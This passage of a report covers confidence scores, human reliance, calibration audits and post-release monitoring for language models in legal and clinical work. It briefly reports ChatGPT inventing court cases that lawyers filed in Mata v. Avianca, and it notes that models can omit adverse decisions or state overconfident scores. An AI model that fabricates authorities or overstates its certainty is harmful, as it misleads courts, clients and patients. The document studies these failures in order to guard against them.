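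Lawyers can use the confidence score to decide which documents to read first and which borderline ones to check. The score does not need to be calibrated for the recall estimate, which comes from a random sample of all the documents the model rejected. But lawyers label that sample, and if they overlook relevant documents in it, the estimated recall will be too high.

Confidential communications between lawyer and client, which are normally exempt from disclosure, need a stricter threshold. Overlooking one relevant email among thousands may do little harm, but giving the other side a lawyer's advice can damage a case. US federal courts can order that such a disclosure does not waive the client's protection, but the other side may already have read the document. A team may therefore let the model reject documents as irrelevant at a confidence of 0.95 but have a lawyer read every document that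 might contain legal advice.

### What lawyers must verify

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a filing in a US federal court, including a person without a lawyer, certifies that its legal arguments have a basis in existing law or in a serious argument for changing it. The signer must first make "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", and the rule makes no exception for text written by software. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a court in New York imposed a $5,000 penalty after two lawyers relied on cases that ChatGPT had invented. Liu and colleagues cite later decisions in which judges imposed heavier penalties because earlier ones had not stopped the practice.

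The American Bar Association's model rules, which most states follow in some form, require lawyers to be competent, to supervise the work they delegate and not to make false statements to a court. In Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, the association applied these duties to generative AI. How much a lawyer has to verify depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who has tested a tool on a sample of contracts and found its summaries accurate may not need to read all the remaining contracts. Before filing anything in court, however, the lawyer has to review the tool's output, including the legal analysis and every citation.

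Checking a sample of a model's output can be enough for document review but not for citations in a brief. Discovery rules require a reasonable search, and both sides expect it to miss some documents. In a brief, a single invented case misleads the judge and the other side, and each citation takes minutes to check.

By May 2024, more than 25 US federal judges had issued orders requiring lawyers to disclose or limit their use of AI, according to Magesh and colleagues. Such orders change, so lawyers have to check each court's current rules. In England, the High Court warned in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (June 2025) that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources. None of these rules allows a lawyer to rely on a high confidence score instead of checking.

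People without a lawyer have the same duty to check citations but fewer means to do so. Liu and colleagues note that US court opinions are public, but no free service has all of them, and commercial databases can charge up to $100 per search. Canada has a free national database, and a tribunal in Ontario could fairly expect a party to confirm a case with "a simple search". For an American without a subscription, a tool that marks a citation as unconfirmed is more useful than one that gives it a confidence of 0.9.

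Lawyers also have to look for what an answer leaves out. The model rules require them to tell the court about a binding decision that goes against their client if the other side has not mentioned it. A model can cite five genuine cases, describe them correctly and give each statement a justified score of 0.99, yet omit the decision that defeats the argument. Scores for individual statements don't cover omissions, so the lawyer has to search for contrary decisions separately.

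## How people act on a stated confidence

A confidence score on a medical or legal answer is useful only if it helps the reader make a better decision. Even a perfectly calibrated score can fail to do this, because the reader may ignore it, treat 0.6 as good enough for a decision that needs 0.95, or already have the information it reflects.

Suppose a doctor starts from even odds and concludes from a scan that a patient has a 70% chance of pneumonia, and a model given the same scan also estimates 70%. If the doctor treats the model's estimate as independent evidence, the odds become 2.33 × 2.33 = 5.4, a probability of 84%. But if both relied on the same features of the scan, the model's estimate adds no information and the probability is still 70%. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study with trainee general practitioners in Germany, one trainee described "a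 false sense of security" when a model came up with the same idea.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

*Over-reliance* means accepting a model's answer when it is wrong, and *under-reliance* means rejecting it when it is right. To measure them, an evaluator needs cases with known answers, including enough that the model got wrong. Suppose a lawyer reviews 100 answers:

| | Lawyer accepts | Lawyer rejects |
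|---|---|---|
| Model right (80 answers) | 72 | 8 |
| Model wrong (20 answers) | 12 | 8 |

The lawyer accepted 12 of the model's 20 wrong answers, an over-reliance rate of 60%, and rejected 8 of its 80 correct answers, an under-reliance rate of 10%. The overall acceptance rate would not reveal these errors, because at 84% it is close to the model's accuracy of 80%.

Rejecting a prediction is not always a mistake. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, describe a doctor who thinks psoriasis is more likely than melanoma but follows up on melanoma anyway, because missing a melanoma would do more harm. If the patient turns out to have psoriasis, a simple count of right and wrong decisions would include this one as wrong. An evaluator can avoid this by asking for the doctor's diagnosis and decision separately.

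*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) measured how much 192 US graduates who did not work in medicine relied on a language model's answers. Each participant answered eight hard medical questions with the help of prepared GPT-4o-mini answers, half of which were wrong, and could follow links or search the web. The participants were in four groups, which saw different displays of uncertainty. The reliance rates below are calculated from how often each group agreed with the model.

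| Display | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.7% | 17.3% | 65.7% |
| One score for the whole answer | 55.1% | 23.4% | 61.7% |
| A score for each step of the argument | 51.9% | 18.0% | 64.6% |
| Shading on uncertain words | 57.3% | 11.4% | 64.8% |

None of the displays improved accuracy, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Shading made people agree with the model more often overall. Scores for each step made people check less, perhaps because the checking seemed to have been done already. They clicked on links for 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% in the group without scores.

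The researchers deliberately did not select answers with good uncertainty estimates, and they note that uncertainty estimates are often overconfident. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to the scores current methods typically produce, and well-calibrated scores might have helped more.

### The wording and length of an answer

Most products show no confidence score, so people judge an answer by how it sounds. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 lay participants estimated the chance that answers from three models, all since replaced, were right. When participants saw the models' ordinary explanations, their estimates distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60. The models' token probabilities reached 0.75 to 0.78, so they contained useful information that the explanations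 did not convey.

Longer explanations made people more confident in the model's answers but no better at telling which answers were correct. Their AUROC on that task was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure".

The researchers then looked only at the responses in which the phrase ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") matched the model's token probabilities. For these, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Lay readers can learn from a warning that an answer is doubtful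 and still lack a way to find a better one.

Small differences in wording can greatly change how often people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's". They relied on 68% of those that began with the neutral "I would answer it's", more than with "pretty sure". The published percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so only the large differences are informative.

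The effect of stated doubt also depends on whether it is worded in the first person. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, found that first-person expressions of doubt reduced people's over-reliance on the model and made their answers to medical questions more accurate. Impersonal wording had a weaker effect.

### Numbers or words

With a number, the reader can apply the cost rule, for example by comparing 0.90 with a threshold of 0.95. Words are easier to take in, but two readers may understand "fairly sure" as quite different probabilities. Models can learn to use either. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025), a model trained to give numbers scored 0.78 to 0.81 for faithfulness (how well the stated confidence matched the consistency of its answers) on three sets of questions, and a version that used words scored 0.76 to 0.78. A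 developer can therefore choose the format that suits the readers, or store a number and convert it to words based on how each reader understands them.

If a product expresses confidence in words, the software should choose a fixed phrase based on the score. If the model chooses the wording, factors other than the score may affect it. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a study in which models were less likely to explain probabilities when a situation was more severe or the user sounded anxious, as is the case for many patients who ask for medical advice.

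Explaining a system's uncertainty seems to have little effect on how confident people are in their decisions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that their confidence averaged 5.78 out of 7 both with an explanation of the uncertainty and with no explanation. Whether the system's certainty was high or low changed their confidence by only 0.2 to 0.4 points.

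In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), explanations of a system's predictions raised people's confidence without raising their accuracy. People who were more confident before they saw a prediction were less likely to switch to it when it contradicted them. Each extra point of initial confidence lowered the odds of switching by about 42%. As a result, confident people rely on the system too little when they are wrong.

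### Sets of possible answers

The best experimental support for any display of uncertainty comes from a randomised trial of conformal prediction sets, reported in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024). Each of the 450 lay participants did one of three tasks: naming an object in a briefly shown photograph, labelling the emotion in a Reddit comment, or classifying a name in a sentence. For each task, one group had no help, one saw the model's top three options, and one saw a conformal set. The top-three lists and the conformal sets contained the right answer about equally often, and participants knew how often.

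Conformal sets made people more accurate than the top three options did in all three tasks, but not consistently faster. In the emotion task, accuracy was 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with three options. The conformal sets were smaller, averaging 2.49 options, and helped most when they contained only one. A new group given larger sets, averaging 2.77 options, was 56.9% accurate.

But the emotion model's first choice was right 67.2% of the time, so people would have done better by accepting it. The same was true of the name task. The trial also had no group that saw a single answer with a confidence score, so it does not show that sets work better than confidence scores. The models classified images and short texts, and experts working with a language model may respond differently.

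Hullman and colleagues doubt that prediction sets suit experts, because a set does not show which of its options is more likely. Readers may also apply the coverage guarantee to a single case, although it holds only on average over many cases. Suppose a model gives disease A a probability of 0.60, B 0.30 and C 0.10, and shows a doctor the set {A, B} with a 90% guarantee. The doctor's examination rules out A but does not help tell B from C. The doctor might think that B is 90% likely, but the model's probabilities give 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10) = 0.75. Showing the probability next to each option would prevent this mistake.

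### Clinicians and lawyers

Nearly all of these participants were lay people, and there is little evidence on professionals. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) tested a prediction tool with 16 practising clinicians. Their diagnoses did not become significantly more accurate, but their confidence rose from 3.51 to 3.73 out of 5 among the nine senior clinicians and from 3.00 to 3.69 among the seven junior ones. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with medical students, found that access to a model raised both accuracy and confidence.

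Clinicians' reported trust in a system does not show how they use it. A systematic review, *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, found only one experiment that measured trust directly, which used cases of possible strep throat. Average trust was 4.95 for a familiar clinical checklist and about 4.6 for two AI displays, but greater agreement with the AI was associated with lower trust. The AI's advice was always correct, so the experiment could not detect over-reliance.

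None of these studies isolates the effect of showing a confidence score. The earlier test of ConfiDx comes closest, and there ConfiDx helped clinicians recognise uncertain cases but hardly improved their diagnoses.

There is even less evidence about lawyers. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) concludes that the evidence needed to calibrate their reliance on AI does not exist. It cites a survey in which 83% of in-house legal leaders could not measure whether their spending on AI was working. A law firm can gather some evidence itself by planting errors in a sample of AI answers and counting how many of those errors its lawyers accept.

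### The case for testing with people

Devic, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *From Calibration to Collaboration*, reviewed 40 methods for estimating language models' uncertainty, all meant to help people decide when to trust an answer. They argue that researchers try to improve measures such as the ECE and the Brier score without checking whether a better value helps anyone.

The reviewers also object to the test questions. Of the 22 benchmarks used for at least two of the methods, 17 covered factual or common-sense questions. By contrast, only 6.3% of queries in one collection of real chats were factual questions. Fifteen of the benchmarks were multiple-choice, and the reviewers judged that none involved decisions where a mistake could do harm.

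Devic and colleagues cite an experiment with older prediction systems in which people did better with uncalibrated advice than with calibrated advice. This can happen when people discount a system's advice. If a reader moves every score halfway towards 0.5, they treat 0.7 as 0.6, and the system would have to show 0.9 for them to act on 0.7. But the exaggerated score would mislead another reader who takes it at face value.

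They therefore call for experiments that compare people who get advice with a score, people who get the same advice without one, and people who get no advice. They answer the objection that such studies are too slow and expensive by arguing that the loss of trust from a poor system can be worse. They cite the software company Epic's sepsis detection tool, which performed so poorly in use that clinicians and nurses tried to keep it out of their decisions.

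However, many confidence scores are never shown to a reader. Software uses them to refer cases or to pass questions to a larger model, and calibration and discrimination matter directly in these uses. Devic and colleagues accept that the usual measures may be enough for them.

Experiments with people are also hard to repeat for every new model. For an experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in over-reliance from 50% to 40%, each group has to judge about 385 wrong answers, and more if the same person judges several. A low ECE alone is no evidence that a product helps its users, so a sensible compromise is to measure calibration for every version of a model and run a new experiment when the display or the users change.

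### Uncertainty that does not fit a percentage

Delacroix, Robinson and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Quantification*, argue that some professional uncertainty should not be expressed as a percentage. They accept that a physician can use a figure such as a 70% chance of a bacterial infection. They contrast this with a patient who visits often with vague, changing complaints that might indicate domestic abuse. The physician has to decide whether to ask directly and what to write in the record, when disclosure could put the patient at risk. More data would not settle these questions, because they depend on values and on how the physician interprets the situation.

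For such a case, Delacroix and colleagues suggest that the system show a message instead of a score, for example that giving the patient more time to tell their own story might reveal something relevant. Physicians, ethicists and patient advocates would decide together when the message appears and how to word it, and would revise it with experience. Delacroix and colleagues worry that a system that reports only percentages would weaken the professional's ability to notice what the percentages leave out.

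But a hospital with 10,000 consultations and time to recheck 100 of them has to choose which 100. A system that shows the message for some patients and not for others has already applied a threshold, even if nobody sees a number. If the hospital knows the number, it can check how often the message was justified and whether it appears too often for some groups of patients.

The number can determine who gets a closer look while the physician decides what to do next. The professions can still choose what the number measures, where the threshold lies and what appears on the screen. It is unknown whether this would improve decisions, because Delacroix and colleagues present an argument, not an experiment. They concede that the discussions would take time, although saving time is the usual reason for buying an AI system.

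### What to show the reader

A numerical confidence suits readers who have a threshold to compare it with or many cases to rank. Evidence suggests that words work better for the general public, preferably first-person expressions of doubt such as "I'm not sure". Listing alternative answers suits tasks that have only a few possible answers and a reader who can tell them apart.

When a system points out missing information, the reader can act on that, and the system can also ask for the information itself. Li, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Uncertainty in LLMs*, report that answers were more reliable with a method that picks clarifying questions by their effect on calibration error. But people may check an answer less carefully after the system has asked them questions.

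Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 lay participants three everyday tasks each, such as choosing a flat, to do with an assistant. Two of the assistant's three replies broke a stated requirement. The assistant first asked half of the participants two questions about their preferences. These participants spent an average of 55 seconds reading each reply, compared with 81 seconds for the others, and accepted 52% of the faulty replies unchanged, compared with 39%. They were more likely to accept a fault in a part of the task that the assistant had asked about (60%) than in another part (43%). They reported no more trust in the assistant than the other participants did.

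They also accepted more of the correct replies, 76% compared with 61%, possibly because those replies matched their preferences. Asking about a fact, such as when a patient took their last dose, might have a different effect. Still, an assistant that asks questions should also list the user's requirements next to its answer so the user can check them.

A designer can also hide doubtful answers and refer the case. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) recommends that systems advising clinicians show only confident suggestions, because a clinician has to verify each one and a wrong one can bias the diagnosis. When an answer is hidden, the screen should state that the system has no opinion, or staff may take its silence as reassurance. Hiding an answer prevents anyone from relying on it, but it also withholds help on the hardest cases, and none of the studies above tested this on clinicians.

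People may stop paying attention to any of these displays if warnings are too frequent. *Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics* (2026) cautions that clinicians may ignore uncertainty information that is too complex, inconsistent or badly integrated into their work, and treat each output as simply correct or incorrect. The major chatbots already warn all users that they can make mistakes, but a warning on every answer doesn't show which ones to check, and Villavicencio and colleagues note that people often accept wrong answers anyway.

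The earlier example of 1,000 cases with 110 errors shows how too many warnings can lead staff to miss errors. Showing a warning whenever the stated confidence is below 0.95 flags 500 cases, including 100 of the errors. A threshold of 0.80 flags only 150 cases, including 59 of the errors. If staff check every warning, the higher threshold catches more errors. But if they tire of 500 warnings and check only a random half, they catch about 50 errors with 250 checks. If they check nine in ten of the 150 warnings, they catch about 53 with 135 checks. A team should therefore record what share of warnings its staff act on, and show fewer warnings if that share starts to fall.

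## How to check calibration before release and keep it afterwards

Every threshold and display described so far depends on a score meaning the same in use as it did in testing. Before release, a team can audit the scores by comparing them with correct answers for the kinds of cases the system will handle. After release, the team has to keep checking, because cases, models and documents change.

### The audit

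1. Fix the task and decide what counts as an error. A legal answer may reach the right conclusion but cite a case that does not exist, so the team needs a rule for such answers before it sees any results.
2. Draw cases at random from the place of use, for example from the last three months of questions to one clinic.
3. Have at least two experts judge each answer without seeing its score. Record where they disagree, because disputed diagnoses can make a calibrated model look overconfident.
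4. Split the cases at random. Use one part to recalibrate the scores and set thresholds, and the other only for testing. All cases about one patient or client belong in the same part.
5. Report calibration, AUROC, and coverage and selective risk at the planned threshold. Give each with a 95% interval, for all cases together and for each important group.

The first step affects both the accuracy figure and the ranking of uncertainty methods. Chen and colleagues, who compare these methods to clustering, show that the ranking changes with how closely an answer must match the reference to count as correct.

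Experts are expensive, so a team may want a language model to do the labelling. Suppose the labelling model accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. A system that is right half the time would appear to be right 60% of the time. If experts label some of the same cases, the team can estimate those two rates and correct the accuracy to (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.50. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) points out that the confidence interval for the corrected accuracy must also include the uncertainty in the labelling model's estimated error rates.

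For teams that do not yet know what a review will cost, Estienne and colleagues propose a score that averages the expected cost over all possible review costs. If answers are free text and the average gives equal weight to every review cost up to the cost of an error, the score equals the error rate plus the Brier score.

### What the number of cases buys

Suppose answers marked 90% are right only 85% of the time. If the scores were calibrated, the observed accuracy of n such answers would vary around 0.90 with a standard error of

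√(0.9 × 0.1 / n)

With 200 answers, the standard error is 0.021, so the gap of 0.05 is about 2.4 standard errors from zero and would rarely arise by chance. With 50 answers, the standard error is 0.042, and the gap is only about 1.2 standard errors, which often happens by chance. Even 200 answers are often too few, because the observed gap varies from sample to sample. A test at the usual 5% level would detect this miscalibration only a little more than half the time, and detecting it 80% of the time takes over 300 answers. Only answers marked about 90% count toward these totals. If a fifth of the system's answers get that score, the team has to label about 1,000 to find 200.

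A small audit can also make a good model look bad. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* (Riley, Snell and colleagues, 2024) simulated 100 audits of a covid-19 prediction model, each with 100 patients, assuming that the model's probabilities were exactly right. For patients with a predicted risk of 0.9, the observed risk ranged from about 0.6 to 1. A common rule of thumb is to use at least 200 cases with the outcome and 200 without it to draw a calibration curve. If the outcome is a right answer and the system is right 90% of the time, finding 200 errors requires labelling about 2,000 cases. Riley and colleagues consider such rules only a starting point, because precision also depends on how the scores are distributed. They offer software that calculates the sample size needed for a given model.

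The ECE needs extra care because chance raises it. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 100 answers in five groups of 20, all with confidences near 0.8, its measured ECE will average about 0.07. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) drew random subsets from 771 test items and found an average ECE of 0.263 with 50 items and 0.240 with 500. The standard deviation fell from 0.038 to 0.008, partly because subsets of 500 share most of their items.

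### A new mix of cases

A model can rank patients as well as before and still lose its calibration when the disease becomes rarer or more common. Suppose a hospital calibrates a system on patients half of whom have a disease, and a general practice then uses it where only a tenth do. If the evidence has the same strength in both places, then

new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds)

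A diagnosis scored 0.8 has odds of 0.8/0.2 = 4. If the disease's base rate falls from 50% to 10%, the base-rate odds fall from 1 to 1/9, so the diagnosis's odds also fall ninefold, to 4/9, which is a probability of about 0.31. A doctor who accepted diagnoses with this score would be wrong about seven times in ten. When a disease is rarer than in the calibration data, scores for it are too high and scores for its absence are too low. The reverse is true when the disease is more common.

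The remedy, known as intercept-only recalibration, is to add the same constant to the log-odds of every score. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, a study of children with Kawasaki disease, used it after finding that a serious heart complication affected 2.4% of patients in Suzhou and 9.7% in Fuzhou. By the formula above, evidence that implies a 20% risk in Suzhou implies a 52% risk in Fuzhou.

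Adding a constant to a model's log-odds is not always enough to recalibrate it. In *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification*, a study of thyroid cancer, the AUROC stayed close to 0.90 at a new site, but the calibration slope was 0.304 instead of the ideal 1. The model's log-odds were about three times too extreme, so it also needed a new slope, as in Platt scaling.

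The formula has another limit with language models, because the base rate implicit in a model's estimate of 0.8 is unknown. Patients in general practice may also have milder symptoms, which makes the evidence weaker. A team should therefore estimate the correction from labelled cases at the new site. A small number may be enough, since *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) cites work in which about 50 cases recovered most of the lost calibration. Checking that the correction worked takes far more, as the sample sizes above show.

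Changes in how people write can also worsen calibration. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* reports that putting the test questions in capital letters lowered accuracy from 68% to 50% and raised the ECE from 0.170 to 0.260. A correction fitted on the normal text brought the ECE down to 0.169, and one fitted on the capitalized text brought it down to 0.116.

### Updated models and reworded prompts

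*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that suppliers sometimes update a model without changing its name. An update can greatly raise or lower the share of cases that pass a fixed threshold. In a test reported in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), two versions of Anthropic's Opus model rated the same 24 papers after being told that about 30% of submissions are accepted. Opus 4.6 accepted 92% of them and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%. Changes to the prompt or the surrounding software moved any one model's acceptance rate by at most 25 percentage points, while the gap between versions was always at least 43. The test used ratings rather than confidence scores, but a threshold on confidence can fail in the same way.

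Some of the difference between two versions may be noise. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) compared old and new versions of three open models as graders and ran each version twice. The answers ranked in the top 30% changed more between versions than between two runs of the same version, by 12 to 35 percentage points. But the two runs of one old Mistral model also agreed poorly. Before attributing a change to an update, a team should therefore run the old version twice and see how much the results differ.

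*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends fixing the model version and rerunning a set of labelled cases whenever the supplier, version or settings change. If the results are clearly worse, the team pauses or goes back to the old version. Checking only the answers most likely to have got worse is risky, because a signal that identifies them after one update may not do so after the next. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026), changes in token probabilities identified such answers on a programming test with an AUROC of 0.80 for one Qwen upgrade, but only 0.59 for the next. A separately trained confidence estimator may still work after smaller changes. The one in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) kept an AUROC of at least 0.87 between stages of one model's training, but worked less consistently on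 later versions trained with RLCR.

Rewording the instructions usually does less damage. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested ten scoring methods on 11 models with ten wordings of the same instructions. On two sets of questions, the score for the same answer varied between wordings in no consistent direction, with an average standard deviation of 0.01 to 0.11 depending on the method. The test was mild because the questions stayed the same and the measure excluded any wording that changed the answer. A team should rerun its labelled cases when it changes the prompt, as it would for a new model version.

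The same study found a more serious fault in most scores, which hardly change when the answer does. Changing an answer's meaning moved verbalised confidence by only 0.03 to 0.07 on average. The usual measures can miss this fault. In a simulation, a score that depended only on how hard the question was had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. If a method can score any given answer, an auditor can replace some right answers with wrong ones and check that the scores fall.

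### Retrieved documents

Giving a model documents to read can make it more confident without making it more accurate. In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four open models that answered questions using retrieved Wikipedia passages. The models' average expected calibration error (ECE) was above 0.4. The researchers then gave two of the models a passage with the right answer plus two others. When the extra passages contradicted the right one, calibration became much worse but confidence stayed about the same. When the extra passages were irrelevant, confidence rose.

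The model therefore errs towards overconfidence, and an audit has to run with the real search system on. Fine-tuning on about 2,000 examples in which the model judged each passage before answering reduced the expected calibration error (ECE). In *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Binz, Soudani and Hasibi (2026) instead trained a small model to compare the answer's token probabilities with and without the retrieved text. The small model still worked well with a different search system, but results were mixed with a different language model.

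### Another language

Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, had 25 open models choose from lists of options in 14 languages. On average, accuracy was 3.5 percentage points lower in the other languages than in English, but confidence was only 1.8 points lower, so the models were more overconfident. A confidence threshold that gave 95% accuracy among accepted answers in English gave 90% in Tamil, which is twice the error rate.

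The remedy is to set a separate threshold for each language. With 50 labelled cases per language, accuracy on new cases averaged 93.7%, and with 200 it averaged 94.7%. But the models then decided fewer cases. At 95% accuracy, they decided 85% of cases in English and 60% in Tamil, partly because the scores separated right answers from wrong ones less well in Tamil.

The test cases should be texts that people wrote in that language. In all 23 comparisons, the models answered the same questions more accurately when a language model had done the translation than when a person had. In a Tamil reading test, the accuracy gap between Tamil and English was 15.3 points with the human translation and 6.2 with the machine translation, so a team that translates its English test set by machine may miss most of the gap.

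### Long tasks

If a task has 20 steps, each 98% likely to be right, and any error spoils the result, the chance of success is 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67. A score of 0.98 is calibrated for each step but far too high for the task. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) therefore defines the confidence at each step as the probability that the whole task will succeed.

Models are poor at estimating that probability midway. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, had five open models answer difficult research questions by searching the web, and asked for a confidence score at every step. Halfway through, average confidence was 77%, but only 31% of attempts succeeded. Average confidence was still 65% at the end. The final score nevertheless separated successes from failures well, with an AUROC of 0.85. At the halfway point, no score exceeded 0.60. The models often switched to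 a different line of search, so their early confidence referred to one they later abandoned. On command-line tasks, where earlier actions are harder to undo, the halfway AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.78.

For research tasks, the remedy for poor calibration is to recalibrate the final confidence score against the outcome of the whole task, and to restart the task when the recalibrated score is low. Restarting gave higher accuracy than interrupting the model midway for the same number of steps. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) fits the correction to the record of the whole attempt, but warns that labelled records are scarce and costly to collect.

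Long conversations can disturb calibration in a less predictable way. In *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026), calibration error rose significantly over five turns in two of three models. Stated confidence did not rise consistently, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 became less confident. A team that expects long conversations should include late turns in its audit.

### Groups that the average hides

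Overconfidence in one group of cases can cancel out underconfidence in another. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, give an example from Qwen3-8B's answers on computer security. Among answers scored between 0.7 and 0.8, average confidence was 76.1% and accuracy 74.7%, which looks well calibrated. But accuracy was 50.0% when the model's written reasoning included several plausible answers, and 90.6% otherwise. The published figures imply groups of 34 and 53 answers, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference is too large to be chance.

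*Multicalibration* requires calibration within every group on a list:

P(y = 1 | p = c, case in g) = c, for every confidence level c and every group g

The groups can overlap, so a question in Tamil about a child's dosage may belong to three groups. To fit the scores, the software finds the group and confidence level with the largest squared gap between score and observed accuracy, weighted by their share of all cases. It replaces the score there with the observed accuracy and repeats until the remaining gaps are small. In the example, the first group's score would drop to 0.50 and the second's would rise to 0.91. On four sets of questions, adding groups based on the model's reasoning to groups based on topic lowered the Brier score by 4.5% to 15.0%.

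Calibrating within many groups takes a lot of labels. With ten groups and five confidence levels there are 50 combinations, so having 200 cases in each would take up to 10,000 labelled cases, or fewer if the groups overlap. In practice the method has to allow some error, and it allows more in smaller groups. A group with 1% of the cases may have ten times the average squared error of a group with 10%. A small group that matters, such as patients with a rare disease, therefore needs its own test. The method also does not calibrate estimates for groups that the team did not list.

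### Confident cases that nobody reviews

Once a system decides the cases it is confident about without human review, nobody sees its errors on them. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases with a threshold of 0.95, the model decides 500 cases and makes 10 errors, while staff review the other 500 and find 100 errors. If an update tripled the errors among the confident cases to 30, the staff's records would look the same. Recalibrating on the reviewed cases would not help, because none of them scored above the threshold.

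Reviewing only the cases a model flags can leave most of its errors undiscovered, because the review finds wrong flags but not missed cases. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) checked 350 LinkedIn records that a Qwen model had labelled, including records it had not flagged. After the sample was weighted to represent all the records, the results showed that the model had missed about 22 cases for every one it had flagged wrongly.

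A team therefore has to check a random sample of the confident cases for as long as the system runs. Reviewers should receive these cases without scores and mixed in with the referred ones, because they may otherwise check them less carefully. Suppose staff check 50 of the 500 confident cases and find 1 error. Each checked case represents ten, so the estimate is 10 errors among the confident cases. Adding the 100 errors found in the 500 referred cases gives 110 errors in 1,000 cases, or 11%. Pooling the reviewed cases without this weighting would give 101 errors in 550, or 18%.

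The sample has to be large enough to reveal a change. With 200 checks, a team expects 4 errors at an error rate of 2% and 12 at 6%. If it raises an alarm at 9 or more errors, it will raise a false alarm in about 2% of samples when the rate is still 2%, and will detect a rise to 6% about 85% of the time.

### A monitoring plan

A team should write down its triggers before release, while it still has no reason to excuse a bad result. The table gives an example for a system with a selective risk of 2% at release.

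| What to watch | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Model version, prompt, settings, document collection | Any change | Run the fixed set of labelled cases before switching |
| Mix of cases, average confidence, coverage, how often staff overrule the system | A week outside the usual range | Label a fresh random sample |
| Average confidence minus accuracy, last 500 labelled cases | More than 0.05 from its value at release, two months in a row | Recalibrate, then test on new cases |
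| AUROC | Whole 95% interval below its value at release | Refer more cases or change the scoring method |
| Random sample of 200 unreviewed cases | 9 or more errors | Have staff review every case until the team finds the cause |
| Selective risk after recalibration | Still above the agreed limit | Withdraw the system |
| Serious harm from a confident error | One case | Suspend the system and investigate |

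The cases in the fixed set never change, so a worse result there suggests that the model has changed. If results get worse only on fresh cases, the cases have probably changed. The second row needs no labels, so it can give the earliest warning. *Validation is not enough*, a study of clinical AI after release, found that signals from the way staff worked were more consistently associated with deterioration than changes in the patient population were. It also notes that calibration checks can be done with partial or delayed outcomes.

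A team that tests once a month at the 5% level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if nothing changes. Requiring two bad months in a row reduces that chance. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) instead uses confidence sequences, which are intervals that stay valid however often someone looks at the results. They are wider than ordinary intervals, so detecting the same change takes more labels.

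When a system reaches a trigger, the team should start with the smallest correction that could work. *Emerging technologies for early risk stratification and precision management* recommends adjusting the intercept and slope first and retraining the model only if that fails. Recalibration suits a system that still ranks cases well. If the AUROC has fallen, recalibration can still make the scores match observed outcome rates, but people will need to review more cases.

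*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* (2026) lists restriction as a step between retraining and withdrawal. A hospital might stop using a system for questions in Tamil but keep using it for questions in English. Both restriction and withdrawal require staff who can take over the cases, so the plan should name those staff and the person who decides when to take either step. Before a withdrawn system returns, it should pass the whole audit again on new cases, including the selective risk test described earlier.
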